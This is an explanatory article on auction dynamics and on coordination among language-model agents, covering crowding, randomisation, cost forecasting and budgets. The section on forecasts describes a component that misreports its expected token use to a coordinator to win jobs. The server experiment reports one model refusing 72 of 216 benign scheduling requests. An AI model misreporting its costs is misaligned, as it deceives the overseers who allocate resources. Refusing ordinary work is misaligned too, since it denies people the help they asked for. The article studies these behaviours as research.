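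Autobidders can act as logic gates. One bidder represents the gate's output, and its multiplier counts as 1 when high and 0 when low. It always wins one cheap slot and also bids on a second, overpriced one. If no input bidder competes for the cheap slot, the surplus from that slot covers the overpriced one and the multiplier goes high. If any input bidder competes, the surplus is too small and the multiplier goes low. The output is therefore 1 only when every input is 0. This is a NOR gate, and any logic circuit can be built from NOR gates.

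Paes Leme and colleagues proved that a market built this way almost always settles if its gates form no loops. With loops, the gates' values may conflict. If three gates form a ring and each outputs the opposite of the one before, no set of values is consistent, so the bids keep moving. In general, deciding whether such a market has a stable state requires solving a logic puzzle for which nobody knows a fast method. These markets are artificial, and the proof doesn't show that real ones contain anything similar, but it does mean that no simple test can work for every market.

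### Chaos, and what it costs the bidders

Cycles are at least partly predictable, but in a chaotic system, tiny initial differences grow until long-range forecasts are useless. *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* proves that autobidders whose bids change continuously can imitate Chua's circuit, a well-known chaotic electronic circuit, to any desired accuracy. The evidence that the imitation is itself chaotic is numerical, not a complete proof.

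For bids that change in separate steps, there is a proof of chaos with only two bidders and two slots, worth 2 and 1 as before. If both bidders start with the same multiplier m, their next one is

m·e^(η(2 − m)),

where η is the step size. Near the equilibrium at m = 2, the error is multiplied by 1 − 2η, much as the error in the compute price was multiplied by 1 − 3γ. Bids that start nearby therefore settle if η is below 1. At an η of about 1.1 they can alternate between 1 and 3, and the proof of chaos applies from about 1.61 upwards. This chaos has a cheap remedy. Keeping the multiplier at 1 or above, which never hurts a bidder, leaves only a regular alternation between two values.

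Chaotic bidding doesn't always change average results. In simulations of this example, the average total value stayed at 4, the same as when the bids settled. In another example, with a single autobidder facing fixed minimum prices, average value and revenue fell well below their settled levels.

Second-price auctions show most clearly that the existence of an equilibrium does not guarantee convergence to it. There is always a set of multipliers that keeps every bidder within its budget without making any of them bid lower than necessary. But finding even an approximate set is PPAD-complete, as *Nash Equilibria in Auctions with Pacing Strategies* (2026) recounts. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but no known fast general method for finding it.

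*Impossibility of No-Regret in Multi-Agent Bidding* (Yang, Kumar and Kroer, 2026) showed that some bidders won't do well without an equilibrium. A bidder's *regret* is the gap between what it got and the best it could have got in hindsight against the same rival bids. If a bidder's reward changes smoothly with its spending, large and lasting swings in its multiplier imply high regret. Unless PPAD problems turn out to be easy, no fast method can guarantee that every bidder has low regret and stays within its limit, even if the platform sets all the multipliers centrally.

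Smaller steps don't necessarily help. When Yang and colleagues simulated the three-bidder ring with steps that shrank as the number of auctions grew, each bidder's total regret still rose in proportion to that number. They point out that a platform can see how much the multipliers fluctuate, and so can treat large swings as a warning that bidders are doing badly.

### When bids settle, and when they needn't

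Whether prices settle depends heavily on the payment rule. Paes Leme and colleagues proved that, with many small items, bidders with return targets in a first-price auction converge to bidding their true values in any market. In that format, a bid above the true value loses money on everything it wins. One simulated market never settled under second-price rules, but charging winners 85% of the runner-up's bid plus 15% of their own was about enough to stop the oscillation. The first-price result is limited because applying one multiplier to all values may not be a bidder's best strategy in that format, so advertisers have a reason to switch to programs that behave differently.

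Afiouni and Kroer (2026), in *Pacing Equilibria in Abstract Mechanisms*, extend convergence to a much wider range of markets with budgets, including some that share out capacity. Under their simplest rule, a bidder cuts its multiplier by a fixed percentage when it overspends and otherwise raises it by a fixed percentage, until it bids its full value. They prove that bids get close to an equilibrium and stay there under two main conditions. A bidder's payment must not fall when its rivals bid less, and it must rise enough when everyone's bids rise together. Second-price auctions fail the first condition because the winner pays less when rivals bid less.

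Their proof also needs small random changes to the bids, which make the probability of winning an auction vary gradually with each bid. Otherwise, a tiny change in one bid could reverse the result and make spending jump.

Auctions can be efficient even if bidding does not converge. *Budget Pacing in Repeated Auctions* (Gaitonde, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies bidders that use the budget rule with α, where each adjustment is proportional to the gap between actual and planned spending. It measures efficiency by *liquid welfare*, which counts each advertiser's value only up to its budget. If all bidders use this rule, expected liquid welfare is at least half the best possible, minus an error term that becomes negligible per auction over time. The result covers first-price and second-price auctions and allows bidders' values to be correlated within a round, but each round's values must be drawn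 independently from the same distribution. Later work extended the guarantee to bidders with return targets.

An operator would hardly accept losing half the value of a data centre, but the guarantee of half is a worst case. Gaitonde and colleagues ran the rule for all bidders at once, in simulations based partly on data from Microsoft's Bing, and regret per auction shrank towards zero. The rings that cycle forever may be rare in real markets, though one set of simulations isn't enough to show that.

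The guarantee also depends on which rule the bidders use. Gaitonde and colleagues show that low individual regret alone does not guarantee any fixed share of the best liquid welfare. *Learning vs. Optimizing Bidders in Budgeted Auctions* (2026) describes a later result for first-price auctions, where welfare is high whatever rule the bidders use, as long as every bidder does nearly as well as it would have with the best single multiplier.

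### Slowing the response

Apart from circuit breakers, which halt trading, the usual remedies make prices or components respond more slowly. The simplest is to change the price in smaller steps, and the compute example shows the drawback. Suppose every component's a rises by 1, so the right price rises from 4 to 5. The price rises by γ for each unit of excess demand, so the excess requests must add up to 1/γ units before the price reaches 5. That is 5 units if γ is 0.2, and 50 if it is 0.02. A very small γ keeps the price stable, but it leaves the system overloaded for a long time whenever needs rise.

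In Afiouni and Kroer's theorem, the guaranteed time to converge is longer in larger markets. The largest permitted step is inversely proportional to the number of bidders, and the guaranteed time is inversely proportional to the step, so with ten times as many bidders the guaranteed time is ten times as long, other things equal. The largest permitted step is also smaller when the random changes to the bids are smaller, so a market with less noise has to adjust more slowly.

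One way to average is for the coordinator to announce the average of the current price and the one its rule proposes, which is the same as halving γ. At a γ of 0.7, the error then shrinks to a twentieth of its size each round instead of growing. If γ is already below 1/3, halving it only makes the price settle more slowly.

With the other kind of averaging, the bids keep moving and only the results over time need to be good. Afiouni and Kroer's second rule works under a weaker condition on payments, but its guarantee is also weaker. Each bidder keeps approximately to its budget on average, and the share of rounds in which it bids much too low falls towards zero. That is probably enough for an advertiser with a monthly budget, but it would not protect a server that crashes whenever requests exceed its capacity.

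A penalty on rapid change slows the components instead of the price. Suppose each component pays half the square of the change in its use since the previous round. If it considers only the current round, it moves halfway towards the amount it would otherwise request. The limit on γ then rises from 2/3 to 2. If total use starts at 12 and the price at 3, a γ of 0.7 now keeps requests between 11.4 and 13.5 units while the price settles at 4. But even the best γ now reduces the error by only about 29% a round over the long run, whereas without the penalty the best γ removes it in one round. The penalty also applies to components whose needs have changed, so a component with an urgent job has to pay extra or wait.

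## When components react alike

Adjusting a price more slowly does not reduce crowding within a single round. In the compute example, a price of 4 gave the three components different amounts because they valued compute differently. When components have identical needs and an all-or-nothing choice, the same signal can lead them all to choose the same resource and crowd it, even though each choice was reasonable on its own. This is called *synchronisation*. Unlike deliberate joint behaviour, it requires no messages or agreement between components.

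### A crowded bar and old queue lengths

The economist Brian Arthur described the problem in 1994 using El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. Each week, a hundred people decide whether to go without consulting one another, and the evening is enjoyable only if fewer than 60 turn up. No forecast that they all share can come true, because they all go if they expect a quiet evening and all stay home if they expect a crowd. Later theorists found that simple players that learn from experience can keep attendance close to capacity if their strategies are different enough, as Mori and Johnson (2026) recount in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*.

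Computer scientists had the same problem when spreading jobs across servers. Suppose a system publishes the queue lengths of ten servers once a minute, and 200 jobs arrive before the next update. If every job goes to the server with the shortest published queue, all 200 go to one server, and after the update the next batch all goes to another. Michael Mitzenmacher showed in 2000 that this policy can perform badly when the information is old. Picking two servers at random and joining the shorter queue works well over a wide range of conditions, because jobs that arrive together mostly compare different pairs.

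Language-model agents can produce the same swings. Ezaki and colleagues ran their server experiment with both servers working before they introduced a failure. Server A could process six jobs a round, and server B could process two. When the 16 agents in each group could see how many requests each server had received in the previous round, all 12 groups behaved identically. All 16 agents went to A, the ten that A rejected went to B, which had been idle, and the eight still waiting went back to A. The average job waited 1.25 rounds. Without the counts, rejected agents mostly tried A again, and the average wait was 0.83 rounds.

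### Nine jobs and two servers

The main test looked at one decision. A program fixed the first three rounds so that nine jobs remained with one round to go. Server A had recovered to full capacity, but the delayed report still listed it as down. The agents also saw a record of a successful request to A in the previous round, and they had been told that A would stay up once it recovered, so each agent had good evidence that A was working.

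If m agents request A and b request B, the number of completed jobs is

min(m, 6) + min(b, 2).

If all nine request A, they complete six jobs and B goes unused. If seven request A and two request B, they complete eight, the maximum possible. Having all nine request A is not an equilibrium, because each agent succeeds with probability 6/9 but would be certain to succeed if it alone switched to B.

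But all nine agents read the same text and could not see one another's choices, so no agent had a reason to switch that the others lacked. Such agents do best by randomising. If each independently requests A with probability p, the average number of completed jobs peaks at 7.40, when p is about 0.74. Even then, they complete all eight jobs only about 54% of the time, when six or seven agents happen to choose A.

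Ezaki and colleagues gave this decision to 24 groups of each of five models. The table shows the average number of jobs completed without the success record, with it, and with both the record and a private random number between 0 and 1.

| Model | No record | Record | Record and private number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.29 | 6.04 | 6.08 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.75 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.12 | 6.00 | 7.38 |
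| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6.21 | 6.00 | 5.71 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.88 | 4.88 | 7.42 |

With the record alone, no model reached 7.40. Luna, Haiku, Sol and Opus sent all or nearly all their valid requests to A. Gemini instead overused B, the smaller server, sending it 147 of its 216 requests. Without the record, Sol had almost always chosen B. The record helped it a great deal, but its groups still got no further than six jobs. Sol and Opus both reasoned at a medium setting before answering, so reasoning alone doesn't solve the problem.

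Telling the agents how many competitors they had didn't solve the problem either. In a separate test, Haiku still chose A every time after learning that nine agents remained. Luna became more likely to choose A under one layout of the capacity report and less likely under another.

Crowding onto one server loses jobs only if that server can't process them all in time. With six jobs left instead of nine, A could take them all. With nine jobs and two rounds left, A could process six and then three. Ezaki and colleagues tried both variations with Luna and Haiku, and no group that had the success record lost a job it could have completed. An overseer therefore needs to compare unanimous choices with capacity and deadlines before treating them as a fault.

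### The same number or different numbers

The private number came with no instructions, but it raised the number of completed jobs from 6.00 to 7.38 for Sol and from 4.88 to 7.42 for Gemini. Luna and Haiku almost completely ignored it. Opus refused to answer in 72 of the 216 cases with the private number, and the experiment counted refusals as waiting, so its result is weak evidence of how it would have divided the work.

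Ezaki and colleagues tested whether having a number is enough to help agents, or whether each agent needs a different one. They generated 24 random numbers and used each of them nine times. In one arrangement, all nine agents in a group received the same number, and in the other they received nine different numbers. Sol completed 5.12 jobs with identical numbers and 7.25 with distinct ones, while Gemini completed 5.50 and 7.25 respectively. Luna improved only slightly with distinct numbers, and Haiku chose A every time.

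Sol sent 160 of 216 requests to A in one arrangement and 158 in the other, so here too an overseer who saw only the average would miss the problem. Sol seems to have applied a threshold to its number. In another run, it never chose B when the number was below 0.7, but chose B in 44 of 66 cases when the number was higher. If the whole group has the same high number, most of it goes to B, which can complete only two jobs.

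*Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes an experiment with a collective loss, in which groups of four agents had a target of one third taking part. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to read an identifier in the prompt as a very large number and take part if it fell in the lowest third of the possible range. When each agent had its own random identifier, groups did about as well as if the agents had chosen independently. When the agents in a group shared one identifier, 91% of Sol's groups and 88% of Gemini's were unanimous, compared with about 20% for independent choices.

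Identifiers also have to differ in the digits that the model uses. Many systems put the creation time at the front, so identifiers created at the same moment start with the same digits. When Ezaki and colleagues gave agents such identifiers, participation rose to 95% for Sol and 93% for Gemini, even though each agent's identifier was different. Explicitly instructing agents to choose at random, independently of the others, helped only partly. With a shared identifier, 61% of Sol's groups and 69% of Gemini's were still unanimous.

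### A warning that everyone reads

*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tested the effect of warning agents that others may be about to make the same choice. Each day, 50 agents running on GPT-5.4 mini chose between two identical roads. Each road took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the fraction of agents on it, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute journey. If every agent had flipped a coin, the average would have been 60.8 minutes.

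When agents knew only their own recent journeys, almost all of them changed roads every day, and the congestion moved with them. The average journey took 96 minutes. Publishing the previous day's travel times for both roads cut this to 71 minutes, and a tip naming the less crowded road cut it to 64. Adding one sentence to the tip, warning that many drivers were expected to switch to that road, raised the average to 95.

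The warning kept about 96% of the agents on one road, apparently because each expected the others to leave it. At a split of 47 to 3, the crowded road took 95 minutes, and any agent on it could have cut its journey to 26 minutes by switching alone. The pattern persisted in all ten groups for 100 rounds. Models from two other families shifted in the same direction but didn't settle on one road. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.4 mini didn't settle on one road to the same degree. The lasting jam may therefore be specific to one model and setting, but the shift towards it is more general.

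People handled the same warning much better. Six groups of 20 people received the warning, another six received the travel times, and all twelve groups stayed close to an even split between the roads. When 5 people shared the roads with 15 agents, the people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. The people's journeys averaged 44 minutes, compared with 80 for the agents'. A component can evidently gain a lot by reacting differently when the others react alike.

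The format of a report can determine whether agents move together. In Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, agents placed around a circle chose whether to advance, stay or move back after reading a description of the others' positions. GPT agents synchronized in every group given numerical summaries and in none given histograms. Claude agents did the reverse at the stronger of two settings of influence between agents, so a format that keeps one model's agents spread out could make another's cluster.

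### Overload in groups of three and four

Mori and Johnson ran a small version of the bar problem with language models. In each round, every agent either requested one unit of a resource or stayed away. If requests were within capacity, agents that made a request gained a point and the others lost one. If requests exceeded capacity, the scoring was reversed. The agents were given the capacity, the number of players and the recent level of demand.

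With four agents and a capacity of two, the smaller models (GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku) overloaded the resource in 53.8% of rounds, and the larger ones (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) in 72.5%. Mori and Johnson compared both rates with the rate for agents that request at random, with probability equal to capacity divided by the number of agents. With four agents and two units, each agent requests half the time, so three or more request at once, overloading the resource, in 31.25% of rounds. In the other setting they discuss most, with three agents and one unit, the random rate is 25.9%.

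Mori and Johnson warn that their runs did not isolate model size. Other things also varied, including the method of adding randomness and the personalities that the prompts gave the agents. With three agents and one unit, a cautious group overloaded the resource in 25% of rounds and an optimistic one in 89%. The comparison of sizes also lacks confidence intervals, so it is weak evidence that more capable models coordinate worse.

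The random rate may also not be a fair standard. The agents were told to win points for themselves, and requesting wins more often than staying away when the others flip fair coins. Requesting wins if at most one of the other three agents requests, and staying away wins only if all three request. If the four agents act independently, the two choices win equally often when each agent requests about 65% of the time, and overload then occurs in about 57% of rounds. The smaller models did slightly better than that. Only the larger models' 72.5% is clearly worse than independent self-interest would produce.

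Overload can also happen simply because demand is too high. If three agents each request the only available unit in nine rounds out of ten, they will overload it in nearly every round, even if their choices are unrelated. Mori and Johnson found little correlation between the agents' choices in the groups that shared a personality, including the optimistic group.

Correlation matters much more in large groups. If each of N components requests a unit with probability p, and any two components' choices have correlation ρ, the variance of total demand is

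Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

With four components and a correlation of 0.1, the variance of total demand is 1.3 times what it would be if the components were independent. With 100 components, it is 10.9 times what it would be under independence, so typical swings in demand are more than three times as wide. A test with three or four agents can therefore miss a weak correlation that would cause serious trouble in a large system.

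### Different models or different inputs

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, reports that a mix of models increases overload when a resource is scarce. Combining models from different developers may therefore not remedy the crowding seen among similar components. Johnson's finding appears to contradict the benefit that Ezaki and colleagues found in distinct numbers.

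Johnson's seven agents used small, old models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, with 124 to 410 million parameters. Each model read a string of digits that gave the number of requests in recent rounds, and assigned probabilities to the next digit. A separate program added up the probabilities of all the digits at or below capacity and used the total to set the agent's chance of making a request. The models were never given the capacity or the number of agents. In some versions, each agent could learn to follow its model's forecast or go against it.

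When capacity was below about half the number of agents, the group that Johnson labels identical had the least overload. No models ran in that group; its overload was calculated by assuming seven independent random choices, each with a probability equal to capacity divided by the number of agents. Copies of one model that learned from experience had the most overload, and the mixed groups came in between.

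On this reading, the two results agree. Ezaki and colleagues gave different numbers to copies of the same model, and some models used these numbers much like private coin flips. Johnson's best result under scarcity also came from independent random choices. Neither experiment shows that identical agents do well when they all read the same information.

Johnson advises a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations to use "identical cheap firmware". That would work if the firmware independently requested a charge for each car with probability 2/7. It would need the numbers of cars and stations, which the models in the experiment did not have. If the firmware instead made every car respond the same way to the same report, the cars would probably all arrive together.

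Mixed groups did best when capacity was plentiful, partly because they asked for too little. In the version where agents with similar habits formed factions, average demand stayed around three or four units even when more was available.

Models from different developers may also make similar choices. In an exploratory comparison, Ezaki and colleagues gave the same identifiers to GPT-6 Sol and two Gemini models. The models' choices agreed 91% to 95% of the time, compared with 53% for independent choices. The researchers didn't test groups that combined these models, but an operator who bought from two suppliers might get less variety than expected.

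### When more information makes things worse

Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, varied how much agents could see of one another. Ten copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model played six games of 20 rounds each. Every agent saw its own history and a brief anonymous summary of the last round. The researchers added between 0 and 90 links, each letting one agent see another's past actions.

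In the bar game, where the bar had room for seven of the ten agents, the group tended to do worse with more links. The same happened in two games where agents could benefit from others' contributions without making their own, and in one of these the group did best with no links. In games that rewarded agreement or discovery, extra links helped or made little difference.

Ilami and Heydari attribute this to how agents react to what they see. In most of the games, the agents copied one another, which is useful when the popular choice is also good for the group. In the bar game, they tended to avoid what others had just done. When many agents do that at once, the bar can fill and empty in waves.

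The arrangement of the links mattered too. In the three games where links did harm, the worst way to arrange 40 links was in two tightly connected clusters joined by a narrow bridge. This reduced the group's results by 13% to 33% compared with the best arrangement. The study used a single small model and only one congestion game, and an extra link didn't always make things worse, so its figures are a poor guide to how much information another system should share.

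In the server experiment, when Ezaki and colleagues cut server A's capacity to three, sharing the record of a success there reduced Luna's completed jobs from 4.71 to 3.75, because more agents rushed to A. But withholding information can do far more damage. Under one set of instructions, Haiku missed 74.0% of deadlines when it couldn't see the previous round's request counts and 19.8% when it could, because the counts showed that A was working again. Components often need shared information to find spare capacity, so hiding it from everyone is a crude way to prevent crowding.

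### Ways to spread the demand

Randomisation needs little information about the individual jobs. A program can generate the random number and turn it into a choice, so the model doesn't have to behave randomly. Ezaki and colleagues tried a version of this in which they told agents to use B if their private number was below 0.22 and A otherwise. Sol and Haiku followed the rule exactly and completed 7.46 jobs on average, slightly above the rule's long-run average of about 7.37 because the numbers drawn were favourable. Luna averaged 7.42.

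A looser rule gave the same instruction to agents with low numbers but let the others decide. It raised Haiku's result from 6.00 to 7.33. In the same test, it lowered Luna's from 6.25 to 5.25, because many of the agents that were free to choose also went to B. In a later test, Luna did better with the looser rule than without it. When a rule leaves some components free to choose, its effect depends on what they choose.

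The waste from random choice shrinks as the number of jobs grows. Suppose there are 900 jobs instead of nine, and server A can complete 600 and server B 200. Both servers fill up as long as between 600 and 700 jobs go to A. If each job goes to A with probability 0.72, the number sent there typically varies by about 13 either side of 650, so some capacity goes unused in fewer than one round in a thousand. A coordinator with thousands of small jobs can therefore rely on chance much more safely than one with nine.

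Distinct signals can work without a rule, as private numbers did for Sol and Gemini, but an operator has to test them on each model. They also helped in the road experiment, which used groups of 20 agents. Journeys averaged 71 minutes when everyone saw the travel times and 95 when everyone got the tip and warning, but 65 when 5 agents got the tip and warning and the other 15 saw the travel times. The travel times drew about 70% of agents to the less crowded road and the warning only about 4%, so mixing the signals split the agents almost evenly between the roads. The right mixture depends on how the particular model reacts, so an update could change it.

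Of these remedies, only assigned shares can guarantee all eight jobs. The coordinator assigns seven agents to A and two to B. This requires the number of waiting jobs and each server's current capacity, and in this experiment the official capacity report was wrong about A. Ezaki and colleagues suggest an AI coordinator that assigns jobs one at a time and updates the remaining capacity after each, but they haven't tested one. They also propose comparing it with a simple scheduling program, which seems sensible because the arithmetic doesn't need a language model.

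Staggered timing lets later components react to what earlier ones have done. If the nine agents chose in turn and could see up-to-date counts, the first six could use A and the next two B. Engineers often add random delays to retries, known as jitter, so that rejected requests don't all come back at once. Staggering works best when there is time to spare. In the server experiment, a second round let all nine jobs finish even though every agent with the success record had chosen A in the first. When only one round remains, an agent that waits misses its deadline.

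## What AI components know about their own costs and budgets

Each agent in the server experiment had one job, and all the jobs were the same size. Most components, by contrast, have to estimate how much of a resource their work will use and how likely it is to succeed. A coordinator that sets prices or shares relies on those estimates, which can be wrong for different reasons.

### One forecast, three explanations

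Suppose a component forecasts that a coding job will take 3,000 tokens, and the job takes 25,000. The coordinator sees the same two numbers in each of these cases:

- The component believed the forecast. It made an honest error, perhaps because it didn't foresee how often it would have to rerun the tests.
- The component expected to use 25,000 tokens but reported 3,000, because a cheap bid was more likely to win the job. This is a misreport.
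- The component has the wrong objective. Its owner wanted it to minimise all the tokens it uses, but the code counts only those in the final answer. The figure of 3,000 is accurate, but it measures the wrong thing.

A record of what similar jobs took may correct an honest error, while metering actual use and charging for it would make misreporting less profitable. If a component's objective is wrong, the code has to be corrected. The coordinator could learn to multiply that component's forecasts by eight, but the component would still waste tokens that its objective doesn't count.

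Changing one thing at a time can help to tell ignorance, misreporting and coding faults apart. If forecasts improve when the component sees its own record, ignorance was probably part of the problem. If they change when only the reward for winning changes, the component is probably misreporting. A coding fault usually produces the same mistake whatever the reward. None of these tests is conclusive, since a component that gains from a low forecast could ignore its record.

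### How well models forecast their own work

In *MarketBench*, Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) had six models read 93 tasks from SWE-bench Lite and estimate, before any attempt, their chance of success on each task and the tokens they would use. SWE-bench Lite is a collection of real software bugs with tests that check whether a fix works. The request mentioned no reward, so there was no obvious incentive to misreport.

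| Model | Stated success | Actual success | Forecast tokens | Actual tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 14,774 | 35,820 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 1,801 | 55,969 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 2,909 | 25,036 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 2,647 | 3,970 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 18,333 | 53,085 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 2,595 | 28,276 |

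The models succeeded on between 75.3% and 80.6% of tasks, but their average predicted chance of success ranged from 61.4% to 92.9%. Only the two Claude models made better predictions than someone who gave the average success rate for every task.

All six models underestimated their token use. Fradkin and Krishnan give the median forecast as 2% of actual use in one place and 19% in another, so the typical size of the error is unclear. The error also varied between models. GPT-5.2-pro used about 1.5 times its forecast and Gemini about 31 times, so a coordinator could not correct every forecast by the same factor. A coordinator that chose the model with the lowest forecast would have picked Gemini, which used the most tokens of the six.

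Part of the gap may come from the phrase "one attempt" in the request. In the actual runs, a model could run tests, read the results and revise its work over many turns. A token forecast based on writing a single repair would be far lower.

### From a forecast to a bid

These forecasts matter in an auction because they determine the lowest payment a component can accept without expecting a loss. Suppose it receives b if it succeeds, pays a penalty F if it fails, and spends c on tokens either way. With a chance of success p, its expected profit is

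pb − c − (1 − p)F,

which is zero when

b = [c + (1 − p)F] / p.

Fradkin and Krishnan used this break-even bid with a penalty of $2. If tokens cost 10 cents and the chance of success is 80%, the bid is (0.10 + 0.40)/0.80, or 62.5 cents. A component that estimates its chance at 93% bids 26 cents, and one that estimates it at 63% bids $1.33. Understating the token cost tenfold only lowers the bid from 62.5 cents to 51 cents, so with a penalty this large, misjudging the chance of success affects the bid much more than misjudging the token cost.

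In the simulated auctions, each model bid alone against a hidden limit drawn at random between $0 and $1. It won if its bid was below the limit, and the limit set its payment, so a model with accurate forecasts did best by bidding its break-even amount. Gemini won 84.6% of its auctions and GPT-5.2 won 5.4%, although both had solved 80.6% of the tasks. GPT-5.2 made an average profit of 0.6 cents per task, but would have made 38.5 cents if it had known exactly which tasks it could solve. All six models earned less than they would have with that knowledge.

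### Why a track record hardly raised profits

Fradkin and Krishnan then gave each model a short record of its performance on the other tasks. The record included the model's success rate, its average stated chance of success, how far it usually underestimated its token use and, where there was enough data, its results on the same software project. The average stated chance rose from 72.7% to 80.6%, close to the actual success rate of 79.0%, and token forecasts improved a little. But average profit fell from 8.5 to 8.2 cents per task.

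The example above shows how this can happen. Suppose a component succeeds on 80% of tasks but can't tell which. If it always states 80%, it bids 62.5 cents every time and earns about 5.6 cents per auction on average. If it knew which tasks it could solve, it would bid 10 cents on those and skip the rest, earning about 32 cents. Correcting only its average confidence therefore earns it a small part of what it could make. To earn the rest, it has to recognise the individual tasks it will fail, and the models got little help from the record in doing that. Even with the record, their forecasts were slightly worse overall than always giving the average.

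Gemini's reported profit of 30.3 cents per task doesn't fit this arithmetic. A component that always states 93% confidence but succeeds on 80% of tasks should roughly break even, because it wins many auctions but pays the penalty on a fifth of them. The figure is hard to explain unless Gemini's failures fell mostly on tasks it didn't win, and it shouldn't count as evidence that overconfidence is profitable.

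The results of a live test on 50 tasks were even less clear. The same six models bid for work, and if one failed a task, the task went to another. This market solved 29 tasks in one run and 23 in another under nominally the same conditions. GPT-5.2 working alone solved 24, a central program that assigned the tasks solved 27, and the market with performance records solved 28. The gap between the market's two runs is as large as any difference between methods, so the test can't show which method is best.

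GPT-5.2 solved 35 of these tasks in a better working environment with twice the time limit, but it used 321 million tokens, compared with 5.8 million for the first market run. Fradkin and Krishnan suggest that agents should eventually bid with estimates of their chances of success at different token budgets. These bids would give a coordinator something much closer to the demand curves in the compute example, but each agent would have to get several forecasts right instead of one.

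### Staying within a budget

A component with a spending limit also has to plan ahead, because an expensive early step may leave too little for the rest of the job. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 765 tasks. Each task had a budget of 50 and offered 20 tools, randomly priced between 5 and 50 per use.

Without cost information, GPT-4.1 mini overspent on 65.5% of tasks and GPT-5 nano on 75.3%. Telling the agents the prices and their spending so far reduced these rates to 32.8% and 12.4%. Agents often overspent by retrying failed calls or exploring without making progress. Nabi and colleagues found that announcing an enforced cap made little difference to success. These results suggest that cost information makes agents spend less, but not reliably enough to replace an enforced cap.

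Liu and colleagues therefore built a planner called INTENT, which checks each proposed call before the agent makes it. It simulates the rest of the agent's plan as if every call worked, then divides each call's price by the estimated chance that the call returns what the agent needs. For example, a call that costs 20 and works half the time counts as 40, because the agent will need two tries on average. If the plan also includes a call that costs 15 and works three times in four, that adds 20, for an estimated total of 60. At the strictest of the usual settings, the planner therefore blocks the first call and shows the agent where the problem in the plan is.

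With this planner, GPT-4.1 mini completed 63.8% of tasks instead of 30.9%, and GPT-5 nano completed 76.0% instead of 48.5%. The software blocked any call the agent couldn't afford, so the fact that no run exceeded its budget is not evidence of self-restraint. The prices were also artificial, whereas a real tool that costs more may well work better.

### Giving a budget away

Components that share a goal may do better by passing their budgets to one another. In *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, He, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested groups of four identical agents on decisions where the facts they all had pointed to the wrong answer. The facts that would correct it were spread among them. Each agent could read one message from another agent or transfer that right to another agent.

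The researchers write that most agents gave their reading budget away, but they count a transfer in only 61% of runs. In about a third of runs, one agent collected enough budget to read everything. Groups that could transfer budgets answered 67.7% of questions correctly, compared with 49.6% for groups that couldn't. When a cap prevented any one agent from reading everything, the agents passed facts along in stages. That raised accuracy from 57.1% to 68.9% on a slightly smaller set of questions.

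Self-organising groups used a lot of tokens. A group with free transfers used 21.3 times as many as one agent working alone. The transfers account for little of this, since groups without them already used 20.3 times as many. The capped groups used 40.7 times as many. When He and colleagues assigned one agent to read everything, accuracy was 86.3% and token use fell to 11.3 times that of a lone agent. In the self-organising groups whose tokens they classified, about two thirds went on coordination, including negotiating transfers and waiting for others.

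The agents were also producing one joint answer, so none had a separate task that would suffer if it gave its budget away. An agent with its own job and deadline might act differently. Even with the joint answer, the behaviour was mostly limited to one model, Qwen3.8-27B. Four of the other five models almost never transferred budgets. The fifth, gpt-oss-120b, did so in 37% of runs but rarely concentrated budgets in one agent.

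### Pricing when demand changes

Hayek's argument for prices assumes that people notice when their circumstances change. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (Ahmed, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested a related ability in a simulated market called Bazaar. One language model competed against three simple programs to sell configurable products to 24 customers over about 80 rounds. The model had its own cost data but had to infer each customer's preferences from the winning offers. Between rounds 31 and 40, half the customers changed their preferences without warning.

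Knowing its costs did not make a model good at setting prices. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 77.9% of sales at an average profit of $1.83 per sale, for a total of $2,614. Claude Opus 4.6 won only 67.8% but made $2.22 per sale, for a total of $2,769. With more thinking, Opus earned $2,976, the highest profit of any model but less than a third of what a seller with perfect hindsight could have earned. A standard statistical learning rule earned $1,426 and outperformed six of the eleven models at their basic settings.

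The models that learned fastest before the change often adapted worst afterwards. GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.5 ended about 19 percentage points below their earlier peak win rates with the affected customers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro ended 3 points above its earlier peak. The models' notes show that they noticed their losses within a few rounds. Those that failed to recover then settled on one new explanation and kept adjusting their offers based on it. A component that shares compute could similarly notice that its jobs have changed but keep requesting about the same amount.

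The customers were artificial and the competitors followed fixed rules, so the dollar figures are weak evidence about real markets. The difference between noticing a change and responding well to it is more likely to appear in real markets too.

### Letting a trained network bid

A component can use a small neural network to set its bids and its language model only to do the work. Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*. In their system, an agent buys a partly finished task, does one step and sells the result to the next agent. The last agent receives a reward if the final answer is right.

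For each stage of a task, the network estimates what the next buyer will pay and subtracts the agent's own running cost. If it expects a resale price of 60 cents and the work costs 5, the task is worth 55 cents to the agent. The auction is first-price, so the network bids less than that, say 44 cents, to leave a profit of 11. In the most successful version, the network lowers the fraction of the task's value that it bids after a win and raises it after a loss. Because it learns from actual sales at different stages of different tasks, it may be able to tell good jobs from bad ones, whereas the performance records in MarketBench mostly gave averages.

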